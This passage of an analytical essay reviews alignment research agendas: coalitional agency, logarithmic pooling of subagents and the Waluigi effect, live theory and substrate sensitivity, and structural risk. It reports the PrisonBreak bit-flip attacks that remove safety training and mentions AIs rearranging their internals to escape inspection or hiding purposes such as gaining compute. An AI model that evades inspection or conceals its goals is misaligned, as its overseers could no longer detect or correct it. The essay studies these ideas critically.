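Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher now working independently, also wants a scale-free theory and has sketched one called coalitional agency. It starts from a problem with Harsanyi's weighted sum. Suppose a firm's two departments each want as much of the budget as they can get and value every pound equally. If the weights differ, a firm that maximises the weighted sum gives everything to the department with the larger weight. If the weights are equal, every division of the money scores the same, and a tiny incentive could lead the firm to give it all to one department. The firm has no way to value fairness between the two. Each department also has a reason to lie about what it wants.

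Ngo proposes that the departments agree on a procedure that rewards honesty, as when one child cuts a cake and the other chooses a slice. Ngo also starts from the opposite case, a single active-inference agent whose parts disagree. A betting market could settle what the agent predicts, an auction what it does, and a vote what it values. Ngo conjectures that parties who bargain over procedures would often end up with something like this combination. The firm's beliefs would then be the market's prices, and its goals would be the result of the vote.

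Critics answered that two rational parties should never accept a deal when another is better for both, and that the best deals are exactly those that maximise some weighted sum of the parties' utilities, choosing between deals by coin toss where necessary. Ngo replied that this assumes too much trust. A department that hands over control has little reason to think that anyone will still consider its interests next year. The reply is convincing for people and firms, but it may not hold for AIs that can prove to each other what they will do. Ngo regards the theory as tentative, and nobody could yet prove or refute the conjecture, because the phrase "something like this combination" has no exact meaning.

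### Agents as probability distributions

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, study a much simpler kind of group, which lets them prove theorems about it. They treat an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes. As in active inference, the distribution represents both what the agent expects and what it aims for. If sales gives "release this year" a probability of 90%, then on its own it would release this year nine times out of ten.

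The paper compares two ways of merging agents $P_1,\dots,P_n$ whose weights $\beta_i$ add up to one:

$$P_{\text{lin}}(o)=\sum_i \beta_i P_i(o),\qquad P_{\log}(o)=\frac{1}{Z}\prod_i P_i(o)^{\beta_i}.$$

The linear pool is an ordinary average, equivalent to picking one department at random, according to the weights, and letting it decide. The logarithmic pool multiplies the probabilities, and $Z$ rescales the results to add up to one. Because the probabilities are multiplied, a department can veto an outcome by giving it a probability of zero.

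Each member's welfare comes from its own distribution. An agent values an outcome at the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome, and its gain from joining is

$$\Delta_i=\sum_o \big(P(o)-P_i(o)\big)\log P_i(o),$$

where $P$ is the pool. The gain is positive if the pool shifts probability towards outcomes that the member already favoured. Lee and colleagues chose the logarithm because training pushes a language model to raise the log-probability of its training text. Language models also produce their next word by adding up scores and converting the totals into probabilities. Any way of splitting those scores into parts describes the model as a logarithmic pool, so the mathematics applies directly to real models.

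Pooling meets Kulveit's requirement about types, because a pool of distributions is a distribution. It also works across levels. If you replace the sales department with two salespeople whose pooled distribution equals the department's, the firm's distribution stays the same.

### When every member can gain

With two outcomes, it is impossible for anyone to gain without someone else losing. Suppose that engineering gives "release this year" 60%, sales gives it 90%, and they have equal weight. The logarithmic pool takes the geometric mean of the odds. Engineering's odds are 1.5 to 1 and those of sales are 9 to 1, which gives about 3.67 to 1, or 78.6%. For two outcomes the gain simplifies to

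$$\Delta_i=(x-x_i)\log\frac{x_i}{1-x_i},$$

where $x_i$ is the member's probability and $x$ is the pool's. Engineering gains 0.186 × 0.405 ≈ 0.08 nats, and sales loses 0.114 × 2.197 ≈ 0.25. If engineering had said 20% instead, the pool would be 60% and both would lose, by 0.55 and 0.66. The reason is simple. Every member wants its favourite outcome to become more likely, but a pool is always less decided than its most decided member, who therefore loses. This holds for any number of members.

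The result depends on treating expectations and wishes as the same. Lee and colleagues also consider agents whose welfare is separate from their beliefs, and then two outcomes are enough. Suppose engineering expects a release with 90% probability but would hate it, while sales expects a delay with 90% probability and would hate that. Their pooled forecast is 50–50, so the probability of the outcome each department wants rises from 10% to 50%.

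With three or more outcomes, everyone can gain even when expectations and wishes coincide. In Lee and colleagues' construction, the members share a favourite outcome, and each has a pet project that the others nearly rule out. The table applies this construction to the firm, with the paper's free parameter set to 0.1.

| | Engineering | Sales | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
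| Release as planned | 89.9% | 89.9% | 89.9% | 97.8% |
| Rewrite the code first | 10% | 0.1% | 5.05% | 1.1% |
| Launch at a trade show | 0.1% | 10% | 5.05% | 1.1% |
| Gain for each department | | | −0.23 | +0.13 |

The logarithmic pool nearly eliminates both pet projects, and each department cares more about avoiding the other's project than about keeping its own. The linear pool leaves each project at 5%. Lee and colleagues prove that no linear pool can benefit one member without harming another, however many outcomes there are. Averaging different distributions makes the group less certain than its members are on average, and this measure of welfare penalises uncertainty.

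They also prove that some sets of agents cannot all gain under any weights. The departments that gave 20% and 90% are an example.

### What the measure leaves out

Engineering's welfare rises by 0.13 when it joins sales, but by the same formula it would rise by 0.23 if engineering decided alone and chose the planned release every time. Joining helps only compared with continuing to choose at random according to its own percentages. Another proof in the paper relies on this feature, since it makes an agent better off by pooling it with a more single-minded copy of itself. The theorems are therefore better evidence for the value of becoming decisive than for the value of cooperation.

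Members also have a reason to exaggerate. In the case with two outcomes, sales can raise the pool from 78.6% to the 90% it wants by claiming to want the release 98.2% of the time. The pool is a weighted average of utilities, converted back into probabilities, so it has the weakness that Ngo found in Harsanyi's sum. Lee and colleagues assume that everyone's true distribution is known. That is reasonable for parts of a neural network that cannot misreport their distributions, but less so for a firm.

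A more serious difficulty is that a gain for a department may not be a gain for the people in it. Lee and colleagues prove this in general, and the firm in the table shows how large the losses can be. Suppose the sales department consists of two people with equal influence. One wants the trade-show launch 90% of the time and the planned release 9% of the time. The other wants the planned release 99.9% of the time. With suitable values for the remaining outcomes, their logarithmic pool is exactly the department's row of preferences in the table. The firm's behaviour is the same as before and the department still gains 0.13, but the first person loses 2.05 and the second loses 0.19. Whether "everyone benefits" therefore depends on how finely the modeller divides the firm.

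Another theorem shows that any distribution without zeros splits into any number of distinct subagents, with almost any choice of weights, so the mathematics doesn't determine where to stop splitting. Lee and colleagues present this as a strength, because a person can have indefinitely many desires. It also means that a language model's output can never reveal which subagents the model has, because infinitely many sets of them would produce the same output. Researchers would have to look inside the model to find the right set.

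The theory also fails on the case Kulveit cares about most, a cult whose members approve of everything. Suppose the firm changes its engineers until they want exactly what it wants. Their distributions now match the firm's, so their gain from belonging is zero, which doesn't count as harm. If the firm is somewhat more single-minded than they are, they may even count as better off. One could score the engineers by what they wanted before they joined, but then an engineer who had simply learned to enjoy a new kind of work might count as harmed. To tell these cases apart, a theory has to describe how the firm changes its members, but in the paper the members and their weights determine the pool, which never acts on the members.

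### Luigi and Waluigi

Lee and colleagues apply their theory to the "Waluigi effect", named after the villainous counterpart of Nintendo's Luigi. Some users have observed that training a language model to be helpful can make it easier to bring out a hostile character. They treat the model as a logarithmic pool of personas. Fine-tuning usually keeps a model close to its earlier behaviour. If the weight on Luigi, the helpful persona, rises while the model's overall behaviour barely changes, another change must offset it, which could be extra weight on personas opposed to Luigi.

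The general theorem supports this only in some cases. If Luigi takes weight from personas that are neutral towards it, an opposed persona has to grow, but none needs to if the weight comes from a similar benevolent persona.

The paper's more striking version, in which a single Waluigi must gain weight, assumes that Waluigi is the only opposed persona and that none of the others loses weight. These assumptions rule out the conclusion, because the weights always add up to one. If Luigi goes from 30% to 40% and no other persona loses weight, Waluigi must fall by at least ten points. The theorem therefore never applies to a case in which Waluigi rises. A proof checker would still accept it, since a statement that covers no cases is technically true.

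The second result, "Waluigi shattering", is that bringing out the hostile persona, Waluigi, and then suppressing it reduces bad behaviour more than strengthening Luigi alone, for a small change to the model of the same size. The proof works because bringing out Waluigi gives the trainer a new direction in which to adjust the model. Similarly, someone who can adjust both bass and treble can get at least as close to the sound they want as someone who can adjust only the bass. The result holds if the new direction was not already available and affects the bad behaviour. But the comparison does not count bringing out a hostile persona against the method, and it ignores the risk that some of the hostility will remain.

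Lee and colleagues did not test either result on a language model. They call the analysis "a theoretical baseline" and add that its components need not correspond to any persona or circuit identifiable in a real model. The second result looks fairly easy to test. Researchers could take two copies of a small open model, reinforce good behaviour in one, and in the other bring out bad behaviour before training it away. They would limit both copies to the same total change from the original, counting the step that brings out bad behaviour, and compare how often each one misbehaves. The comparison could favour either method.

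### Objections to the hierarchical frame

One objection is that the frame adds little to the existing study of multiple agents. The reviewer who proposed the coin-toss criterion was not entirely convinced that hierarchy matters, but agreed that someone should work out when a system of agents counts as a single agent. A good answer might even make the problem smaller, because if we can treat a person with conflicting desires as one agent, alignment researchers can ignore the conflict. The reviewer also thought that a full theory would first need a better account of single agents, whereas Kulveit works in the opposite order.

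Another commenter disputed Kulveit's claim that one could reasonably model the first AGI as composite, much as one can a human mind. The commenter called this a poor model of a human mind, more popular with computer scientists than with neuroscientists, and expected the parts of the first AGIs to have different abilities without being much like agents. The pooling theorems can't settle this disagreement, because they allow every model to be split into subagents whether or not the split is informative.

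The same commenter had earlier asked whether the key question was still whether the agent at the top is aligned. Kulveit answered that "top" is ambiguous. In a hierarchy of power, the top of a firm is its chief executive, but in Kulveit's sense it is the firm as a whole, which may be weaker than some of its members, as with the tea society. The distinction is useful because a firm with a decent chief executive can still behave badly. But the objection still holds if one AI system directs all the others and can overrule them. In that case, aligning that system is most of the problem, and a theory of wholes and parts is less urgent.

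A third critic doubted that one theory could fit every scale. Ants in a colony cooperate because they survive or die together, and a company can plan ten years ahead only if its rivals cannot bankrupt it sooner. On this account, you understand a group by learning how selection acts on it, which differs from one level to the next. This alternative to Kulveit's approach has the advantage of making predictions, such as that firms in industries with faster turnover should plan over shorter periods.

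### How the agenda does on the five tests

Kulveit's request as a whole is not yet a well-defined problem. It is easy to check whether a theory uses the same type of object at every level, but two competent people could disagree about whether it is "expressive enough". Parts of the agenda are more precise. Lee and colleagues ask under what conditions a group in which everyone gains can be divided further without anyone losing, and a mathematician could start on that today. Kulveit also suggested to Filan asking whether the value of a given position in a board game changes if both sides become equally smarter, which could be studied with only a game and some players. Answering that would be a first step towards knowing whether a fair bargain between the parts of a mind stays fair as the mind becomes more capable.

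Anyone who has the distributions can calculate the welfare measure, and anyone who works through the table will get 0.13. But nobody knows which distributions to use for a real language model, so the agenda passes the second test in theory but not in practice, much as Critch's definition does. Its prospects are somewhat better than that definition's, because researchers can examine the inside of a neural network to look for its parts, which they cannot do with a country.

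The theorems pass the third test, because the definitions don't make it obvious that mutual gain is impossible with two outcomes but possible with three, or that a department can gain while everyone in it loses. The results on personas add much less, since one version applies to no cases and the other shows only that having an extra control is an advantage.

The evidence that outsiders can use the theory is encouraging but thin. Ngo does not belong to Kulveit's group. Lee and Kondor are at the University of Chicago, a MATS fellowship supported Lee's work, and the paper appeared at ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences. People can evidently prove results about wholes and parts without Kulveit's supervision. But the paper only extends the theory and gives no example of using it to achieve a further goal.

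Neither Kulveit nor Lee and colleagues report that a developer has trained or tested a model differently because of this work, so it has not passed the fifth test. Kulveit seems to have expected slow progress. In 2024 the group divided its time between the theory and experiments in which language models negotiate, for instance over the price of a car. Kulveit described the experiments as more tractable, since anyone with paid access to a model can run them and see the result quickly.

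## Live theory: whether work without fixed definitions can be tested

Critch's boundaries and the theorems about pooled agents both give answers that depend on how the user divides up an organism or a firm. Sahil would have AI produce a suitable definition for each case instead of looking for a single correct one. The worry for a funder is that a theory that changes with every case could never be shown to be wrong. A fair test seems possible, but nobody appears to have run one yet.

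### From templates to prompts

Sahil begins with how ideas have spread until now. People find a pattern that several cases share, write it as a formula with variables, and fill in the variables for each new case, like the names in a mass email. This takes less effort than having an expert fit the idea to each case by hand, but the formula leaves out anything it has no variable for.

In an online discussion, Sahil argued that AI will be only mildly creative for a while but will become much cheaper, faster and more reliable. It can already turn informal instructions into formal ones, such as a comment into code. On this view, ideas will be able to spread without a fixed structure. Someone who writes a prompt for emails instead of a template doesn't need to know what the finished emails will have in common. Similarly, an expert could write a "theory-prompt" containing intuitions, examples and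 perhaps some mathematics. A user would add an "application-prompt" describing their own system, and AI would combine the two into a definition or model for that system.

The group's usual example is deception. In *Management of Substrate-Sensitive AI Capabilities (MoSSAIC)*, Farr and colleagues (2025) call concepts like deception family resemblances, a term from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. Members of a family may each look like some of the others without all sharing any one feature. On this view, deception could be defined exactly for a sales chatbot and exactly for a trading program, even if no formula turns one definition into the other.

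The group cites a precedent from economics. In *Inflation is Conflict*, Lorenzoni and Werning argue that the immediate cause of inflation is conflict over relative prices, and they work out what this implies in several models. Their work shows that an idea can be useful without one official formula. But they chose the models themselves, and each model is exact, so other economists can check it.

An AI's choices would be harder to check. The mathematician Terence Tao has written that experts mostly think in intuitions and then translate them, "possibly incorrectly", into formal language. Proof checkers can catch many of those errors in mathematics, but there is no such checker for a definition of deception. Suppose a company asks an AI to adapt the concept to its sales chatbot, and the AI returns a definition that permits hiding a product's faults. That definition could be exact and fit the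 business well, and still be wrong. A fixed standard has the advantage that the people it constrains can't adjust it to suit themselves, and live theory has no replacement for this safeguard yet.

The argument also depends on timing. Groundless (2025) describes a "sweet spot" in which AI is cheap and fast but only moderately intelligent, so people still have to supply the insights. The Jacobian counterexample of 2026 partly fits this description, since a person suggested the problem. But the group accepts that this period may be short, and people will have little reason to write theory-prompts if AI becomes better at coming up with the ideas.

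### Why safety methods may not transfer

Live theory has a companion argument about substrates. A substrate is the physical or computational medium in which an AI system runs, such as its memory chips or the format in which it stores numbers. Farr and colleagues also count a network's architecture as a substrate for its weights, the numbers it learns in training.

Farr and colleagues mainly criticise mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal parts. They say it relies on two assumptions, that the structure of networks will stay much the same as AI improves and that this structure will go on predicting behaviour. These assumptions could fail if someone gave an unchanged model new tools, or if people invented a different architecture. AI systems might also modify themselves or help invent architectures that people barely understand. Farr and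 colleagues worry that an AI could rearrange its internals to escape inspection and, like Großmann, that individually safe AIs could be unsafe together.

In 2026 a team mentored by two of these researchers collected evidence that safety can depend on layers that most evaluators ignore. The most striking cases involve storage formats. Developers often store a model's weights in fewer bits after training to save memory, and this usually has little effect on benchmark scores. In *PrisonBreak* (2024), Coalson and colleagues showed that flipping fewer than 25 bits could remove the safety training from a model in a common 16-bit format. Zahran and colleagues (2025) tested such attacks on other formats. With at most 25 flips, the attacks succeeded less than 20% of the time against an 8-bit floating-point format, but a 4-bit integer format was almost as vulnerable as the 16-bit one. *PrisonBreak*'s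 original method does not apply to integer formats, because it targets exponent bits, which integers don't have.

These results support the warning about substrates but are not evidence for live theory, because the researchers used ordinary methods, measuring the success of attacks in one format after another. A funder who accepts the warning could just pay for more tests of this kind.

Farr and colleagues think abstract theory has the opposite fault, since it leaves out details that matter in real systems. They illustrate this with quicksort and mergesort, two ways of sorting a list. The typical running times of both grow at the same rate in theory, but their speeds differ on real machines because the methods use memory differently. The group has published opposite accounts of that difference. In one, mergesort jumps between scattered places in memory while quicksort works through it in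 order. In the other, from 2026, mergesort reads memory in order and quicksort causes more delays on long lists. The group drew these contradictory conclusions from the same sound insight, that hardware matters. Timing both programs would settle the matter for a particular machine, but nobody can check a claim about deception that way.

The 2026 team also wrote a formal definition of a substrate, which is surprising for a group that doubts fixed formalisms. The definition covers four things: the programs a substrate accepts, the behaviour each program produces, the resources available, and what an observer can see. The last part is useful to evaluators because a safety test can miss behaviour that its prompts never bring out, just as a fraud detector that monitors only a bank's website will miss the same fraud committed by telephone.

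The team also proposes a similarity score, which is 1 if two substrates can produce exactly the same behaviours and 0 if they share none. They apply it to two small networks that add numbers on a clock with 59 hours. Both always give the right answer, but one adds angles around the clock face, while the other finds the midpoint between the two numbers and checks which slice of the face it lies in. Their similarity is 1 if "behaviour" means the final answer, but 0 if it means how strongly a network favours each possible answer. Like Critch's infiltration, the score depends on a choice the definition leaves to the user.

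### High-actuation spaces

Before calling the project live theory, Sahil called it *High Actuation Spaces*, which is also the title of its outline for a 2024 research camp. A high-actuation space is a setting in which changes take very little effort and time, but still take some. For example, when you imagine a laptop with zebra stripes, part of your brain physically rearranges itself almost at once. Sahil expects much more of the world to become this responsive as AI spreads.

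Money is another example. It has gone from cattle to coins to cards, and each form needed less physical material, but money will always need some. Sahil therefore talks about substrate flexibility instead of substrate independence. The distinction is a reasonable warning against theories that treat a future AI as a set of goals with no hardware.

It is less clear what else follows from the concept. Sahil draws eleven properties from the example of hand gestures, including that their meaning depends more on social convention than on mechanics. The properties fit handshakes well, but the outline gives no way to tell whether a particular AI system is a high-actuation space. One reader asked for the meaning of the term instead of more examples. Demski wrote an explanation, *What, if not agency?*, but warned that it falls somewhere between his own thinking and Sahil's and "might not be endorsed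 by anyone".

### The telic DAG

The most mathematical part of the programme is a proposed diagram of purposes. In a causal directed acyclic graph (DAG), an arrow means "x causes y", and the arrows never form a loop. In a telic DAG, named after the Greek word for purpose, an arrow means "x is instrumental for y", and the arrows connect goals, values or commitments. For example, buying flour and buying eggs would each have an arrow to baking a cake, because both serve that goal, even though neither purchase causes the other.

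A 2024 funding proposal, Manifund's *Collaborating with Sahil K to develop a DAG formalism to express instrumentality*, explains how this might help with alignment. If most of an AI assistant's activity served its user's request but some served a separate aim of gaining computing power, the diagram would show two clusters with different purposes. The proposal calls this "telic decoupling" and treats alignment as the task of preventing it. An AI that constantly rewrites itself might keep the same purposes, so a map of its purposes could stay accurate after a map of its parts became outdated.

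The ordinary diagram may be enough, since it can show the wish for a cake as a cause of both purchases. Telic DAGs would have to handle cases where this fails, perhaps an AI with no lasting component that holds the wish. Researchers would also need a way to discover an AI's purposes, which a deceptive AI would try to hide.

The plan was to start from the mathematician Brendan Fong's category-theoretic account of causal diagrams and "dualise" it, which roughly means systematically reversing its arrows. The applicants acknowledged that there was no clear method for doing this. They set aside fifty hours to find something testable, but were "currently unclear on what this would look like".

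MATS took the work into its summer 2024 programme, according to a comment Farr posted as mfatt. A year later, the *Theory* page of Arb Research's survey still described category theory only as "intended to provide guarantees" that the abstraction is valid. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a guarantee or a worked telic DAG of a real AI system. The proposal also described a failure to obtain the formalism as worth publishing, but nobody seems to have reported one either.

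### What the group has built

Much of the practical work is software for conversation and text. About twenty people built eight prototype interfaces at the 2025 AI Safety Camp, an online research programme, according to Groundless' *Research* page. Three teams continued afterwards, and *Groundless Alignment Residency 2025* (Prasad, 2025) describes a plan to turn their prototypes into polished products. The group has also published a good deal of writing and video. One collaborator's post, *Live Governance*, extends the ideas to law and government.

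| Output | What someone can do with it |
|---|---|
| Live Conversational Threads | Follow the tangents of a conversation as it happens and export ideas from it |
| Vibe Decoding | Get help spotting AI-written text that only looks relevant |
| Soloware | Share ways of viewing a text, which other people's AI agents can borrow with credit |
| MoSSAIC paper and posts | Study the argument about substrates |
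| Eight conversations between Sahil and Demski | Watch or read about sixteen hours of discussion |
| Three camp projects, January–April 2026 | Work with a mentor on interfaces, substrates or forecasts about AI |

The prototypes might become part of the infrastructure needed for live theory, but none of them adapts an expert's insight about AI safety to a system the expert has never seen. Groundless' list of its research contains no theory-prompt for deception or any other safety concept, although theory-prompts are what researchers would produce under live theory. There also seems to be no published trial of any of the interfaces, and no count of their users. On his page, Prasad told readers to request access to the latest demonstrations.

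The forecasting project, AI 2037, explored the claim that AI will keep struggling to have "integrity" even as it becomes more intelligent and efficient. It asked participants to help make specific bets. These could have been easier to check, since a dated bet can clearly fail, but the group's research list does not include any.

### The exchange over "sensitivity"

Sahil's account of what goes wrong with AI centres on a lack of sensitivity. Groundless applies the term widely, describing unfairness as insensitivity to differences and death as an extreme case of insensitivity to a person's aliveness.

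One commenter on Sahil's introduction to live theory found the connection to alignment vague and asked whether misalignment is a lack of sensitivity, since a misaligned superintelligence could be extremely sensitive to context and use that sensitivity for its own goals. Sahil agreed that this would be dangerous, and said that a personalised torture chamber is probably much worse than a standard one. But Sahil was using the word in a fuller sense, in which you are sensitive to something when its meaningfulness "spurs responsive caring action", so an AI moved only by its own goals is insensitive to yours.

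This answers the objection by making care part of the definition. The commenter accepted the usage but suggested a separate word, perhaps "adaptability", for responding to context without caring. Cheap AI that tailors a letter or a theory to its setting provides adaptability, and so does a con artist who tailors a story to each victim. Sahil's argument from templates to prompts doesn't explain how adaptability becomes care, which is most of what alignment researchers want to know.

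Sahil also said that getting an AI to internalise particular values is the point of live theory, and described the worry that an AI's use of a word like "love" might connect only weakly with what people mean by it. The commenter replied that internalising a concept is different from internalising a value, since someone can understand exactly what you mean by "good" and do the opposite. The commenter then defended live theory more modestly, saying that many people worked out their approach to AI safety before they expected language models, and may have neglected how well such models can fill in informal definitions. That seems right, and it is a reason to try live theory that doesn't depend on any claim about care.

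The philosopher Steve Petersen, who likes the project, asked what sensitivity is. Sahil generally holds that there may be no single formal definition, but that near-future AI infrastructure might support a usable "live definition". Critics can't test this answer until such a definition exists. Another reader asked for a clearer statement of the core arguments, and Sahil responded with the list of claims about AI and theories. The list is much easier to assess, but Sahil noted that it leaves out the relevance to risk and referred the reader to the MoSSAIC paper for that.

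### A fair trial

Researchers could test whether live theory helps people apply safety insights to new systems better than a fixed method does, though nobody can yet test whether it would make AI care about people. For example, a few experts on deception could spend a week writing a checklist and another week writing a theory-prompt. An independent team could then pick a dozen AI systems the experts haven't seen, such as a sales chatbot, a coding agent and a group of agents with a shared memory, and secretly make some of them mislead their users.

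Four groups of reviewers then look for the deception, all with the same amount of time. The first group uses only the checklist. The other three get advice from the same AI model, which receives a description of each system. The model also receives the checklist for the second group, the theory-prompt for the third, and nothing more for the fourth.

The last group matters because today's models may already have learned a great deal about deception. If its reviewers do as well as those with the theory-prompt, the model's existing knowledge explains the result, and the experts' insights added nothing. If the checklist works as well as the theory-prompt once an AI adapts it, then AI is useful for applying theories, but there is no need to replace fixed ones. More specifically, live theory implies that the theory-prompt's advantage should grow as the systems become less like those the experts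 had in mind. If it doesn't, the central claim is doubtful.

The independent team could count deceptions without defining deception, though Groundless might object that nobody can. The team could show users what a system knew and what it told them, then ask whether the system had misled them. Juries decide fraud cases in a similar way, without a formula that covers every fraud. False alarms would have to count against the reviewers, since otherwise the best advice would be to suspect everything.

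The trial would cost little, but planted deceptions may be cruder than those of a capable AI with its own reasons to hide something. The model giving the advice might also be untrustworthy, and this risk grows if people come to rely on AI to adapt every safety method.

### Whether the five tests are fair to live theory

Sahil thinks of alignment as continuing care, for which even the word "solution" is misleading. Asking for a stated problem is still reasonable, because the test requires only particular questions, and continuing care raises them. A doctor who cares for a patient for decades, for example, still has to find out whether a drug is working. Live theory has not yet supplied a question of this kind, though the trial above would.

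Requiring a definition or measure comes closest to begging the question against live theory, which denies that concepts like deception have one definition. But the test can do without one, because people often independently reach the same judgment without a definition, as when they agree that chess is a game. A fair version would give two teams the same theory-prompt and the same AI system and see whether they agree about its behaviour. Nobody seems to have tried this. "Sensitivity" fails even this version for now, because Sahil's explanation gives no way to tell care from a good imitation of it.

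Live theory has no result of its own that could have turned out differently. The group says that it will carry insights between contexts better than formulas do, and a comparison can test that claim, even though Sahil could reply that live theory is a way of doing research and not a hypothesis. There is also no sign that a developer or government has changed a decision about AI because of it, though the programme is young.

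One test of live theory is whether outsiders can use it, since it aims to let people use an expert's insight without learning it from the expert in person. So far there is little evidence that they can. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, included the MoSSAIC paper in its technical curriculum, so people outside the group are reading it. But most of the people who have built things worked with Sahil or the group's mentors. Groundless still spreads its ideas largely through long conversations, mentoring and residencies, and Prasad's proposal quotes Demski's view that the right relationship between humans and AI "has to be pursued close up". That may be true of relationships, but relying on close contact fits poorly with a theory about making insight portable. Groundless could write a theory-prompt for live theory itself, give it to researchers who have never spoken to anyone in the group,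 and see what they can do with it.

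## Structural risk: from a category of harm to a research question

Sahil's group doubts that a concept like deception can have a single definition. Researchers have defined "structural risk" in several ways since 2019 and still disagree about whether it means one kind of harm or a way of looking at every kind, although the argument behind the term is clearer.

### Changing one participant or changing the conditions

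People look for a malicious user to stop when they see a harm as misuse, or for a careless engineer when they see it as an accident. Zwetsloot and Dafoe think that in many situations changing that person's behavior would hardly reduce the risk.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten companies each have a 2% chance of releasing a dangerous AI this year because they are afraid of falling behind. If these risks are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. Making one company perfectly careful lowers this only to 17%, and may not lower it at all if its customers move to a less careful rival. A rule that cuts every company's chance to 0.5% lowers the overall chance to 5%.

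Zwetsloot and Dafoe take an example from the First World War. European armies relied on interlocking railway timetables, so governments had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent interpretation, this helped turn largely defensive decisions into a general war, although the railways worked as intended and nobody misused them. Historians still debate this interpretation, which is harder to test than a claim about a faulty brake because nobody can rerun 1914 without the railways.

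AI could change the conditions in which people make decisions, as the railways may have done. Nuclear deterrence relies on each side being able to strike back after an attack. If AI helped one state find another's hidden missiles and submarines, the second state might escalate first in a crisis for fear of losing them. The war that followed might involve no AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say it "remains to be seen" how plausible this scenario is. AI could also favour attackers over defenders in computer networks, which would give states more reason to break into each other's systems pre-emptively. It could also create monopolies if large companies gain more from it than small ones.

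Existing conditions also affect how people build and use AI, as they did when Uber's engineers switched off the emergency brake. A national regulator can order every carmaker to keep emergency braking enabled, but no authority can give a similar order to every army. Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, thought the United States would adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage from their speed. If its adversaries reason the same way, each side's restraint depends on what it believes about the other.

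AI companies may be under similar pressure. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that these companies face the same organisational dynamics that preceded the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. "Normalisation of deviance" means getting used to breaking safety rules because nothing has gone wrong yet. The comparison is worrying, but all three cases ended in disaster, so they cannot show how often organisations under the same pressure avoid one.

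### Processes that survive a change of participants

Critch takes this argument further with robust agent-agnostic processes, which continue even if someone replaces a participant. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped Critch with the concept, says that the roles in such a process explain it better than the particular agents who fill them. To understand a market, for instance, you would ask whether it has monopolies, unions and independent regulators before asking what any one firm might do.

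*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* also gives a military example in which two countries use AI to watch each other's weapons, and each promises all-out retaliation. Either the AI retaliates automatically or human officers act on its warnings, and in both versions a false alarm leads to everyone's death. Calling this an accident is reasonable because more reliable sensors would help, but relying less on threats would help too. Critch does not think all RAAPs are bad, and supports a proposal for a market in which organisations compete to regulate AI well.

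### A production chain with obedient managers

Critch's stories about automated companies are meant to show that aligning each AI with its owner may not be enough. In a smaller example, a mine, a steelworks and a robot factory trade with each other, and each has an AI manager that does what its board wants. The boards review their managers' decisions every week. Then a rival steelworks drops its reviews and delivers faster, so the robot factory changes supplier. The first steelworks' board tells its manager to stop waiting for approval. The manager warns that it will make more decisions the board dislikes, and the board accepts this. The mine and the factory soon do the same. Together the companies now take more water from the local river than any of the boards would have approved, but a company that slows down alone will lose its contracts.

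In this example, each steelworks gets a payoff of 3 if both keep their reviews and 2 if both drop them. If only one drops them, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. A manager that serves its board will recommend dropping the reviews whatever the rival does, so both boards will end up with 2 instead of 3. A better understanding of what its board wants would not change the manager's advice.

But the same payoffs give both boards a reason to make a deal, and an AI manager that can run a steelworks can probably propose one. Critch answers that the companies may still fail to agree, partly because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. He therefore wants more research on how AI-run companies could bargain. But governments can impose a deal, and they have a strong reason to if their citizens are about to run out of water. In one of Critch's stories, countries with strict rules relax them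 or lose influence. This is plausible for a small country, but less so for the few large states that control most of the computing industry and could act together.

Critics also questioned whether the managers in Critch's stories are aligned. A manager that keeps expanding while its owners die of thirst is misaligned in the ordinary sense. Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree, and that each board might accept a little less of it to keep up. This explains well how the boards come to give up their reviews, but it explains human extinction less well, because by then either the managers are ignoring their owners' most basic interest or every attempt at a deal has failed.

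The argument also depends on how much it costs a company to look after people. Suppose a company's wealth grows in proportion to the share of its earnings that it reinvests. If most companies reinvest a share $s$, one company reinvests a smaller share $r$, and the economy grows by a factor of $G$, then the company's share of the economy is multiplied by

$$G^{\,r/s-1}.$$

With $s=0.99$, $r=0.95$ and $G=10{,}000$, this is 0.69, so the more generous company loses less than a third of its relative size while the economy grows ten thousandfold. If it reinvests only half its earnings, it loses about 99%. Caring for people therefore has to be expensive before competition eliminates the companies that do it. Critch thinks it would be expensive early on, when waiting for human decisions slows a company down, but the stories do not include an estimate of how expensive.

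Companies may also be less efficient than the stories assume. One reviewer, who makes everyone they mentor study Critch's post, doubted that a large part of the economy always adopts the most efficient method. Big firms can stay inefficient for years, and customers can object to automation. Another reader called the post a distraction from the larger problem of AI systems with their own goals. The steelworks example shows that a group of companies can do something none of their boards wanted even if every AI obeys its board, but it doesn't settle which problem is larger.

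### Kilian's classification

In *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, Kilian (2024) tried to turn the structural perspective into a research programme. The paper's latest version, from May 2025, divides structural risks into three groups.

| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Prior structural causes | Software developers have a strong norm of publishing their work, so someone releases a powerful model that others can misuse |
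| Prior AI-system causes | Recommendation algorithms on social media gradually change what people want to see |
| Harmful feedback loops | States and companies race to develop AI, and each one's progress makes the others hurry |

Kilian's main example of a feedback loop is the rivalry between the United States and China. China's policy of combining civilian and military research increased American distrust, and the United States restricted sales of advanced chips. According to Kilian, these restrictions created a black market and accelerated China's own chipmaking.

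The groups overlap a good deal. Kilian describes the classification as "somewhat of a chicken-and-egg problem" and says all structural risks involve feedback loops. Kilian calls the social media example a feedback loop, although it belongs to the second group. Kilian also traces all three groups to trust, power and incentives, but it is hard to think of a human conflict that involves none of these.

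Kilian's proposed methods are more specific. The first is an index like those that rate countries for political risk. It would score how quickly AI spreads, how far companies and armed forces integrate it, how well policy keeps up, and how dependent people become. The result would depend heavily on the weights. Suppose higher scores are worse, and one country gets 2 for policy and 8 for the other three measures, while another gets 6 for all four. With equal weights, the first country looks riskier, with an average of 6.5 against 6. If policy counts for half the total, the first country's score falls to 5 and it looks safer. Researchers can check a political risk index against later coups and defaults, but Kilian does not say which events would show that this index was wrong.

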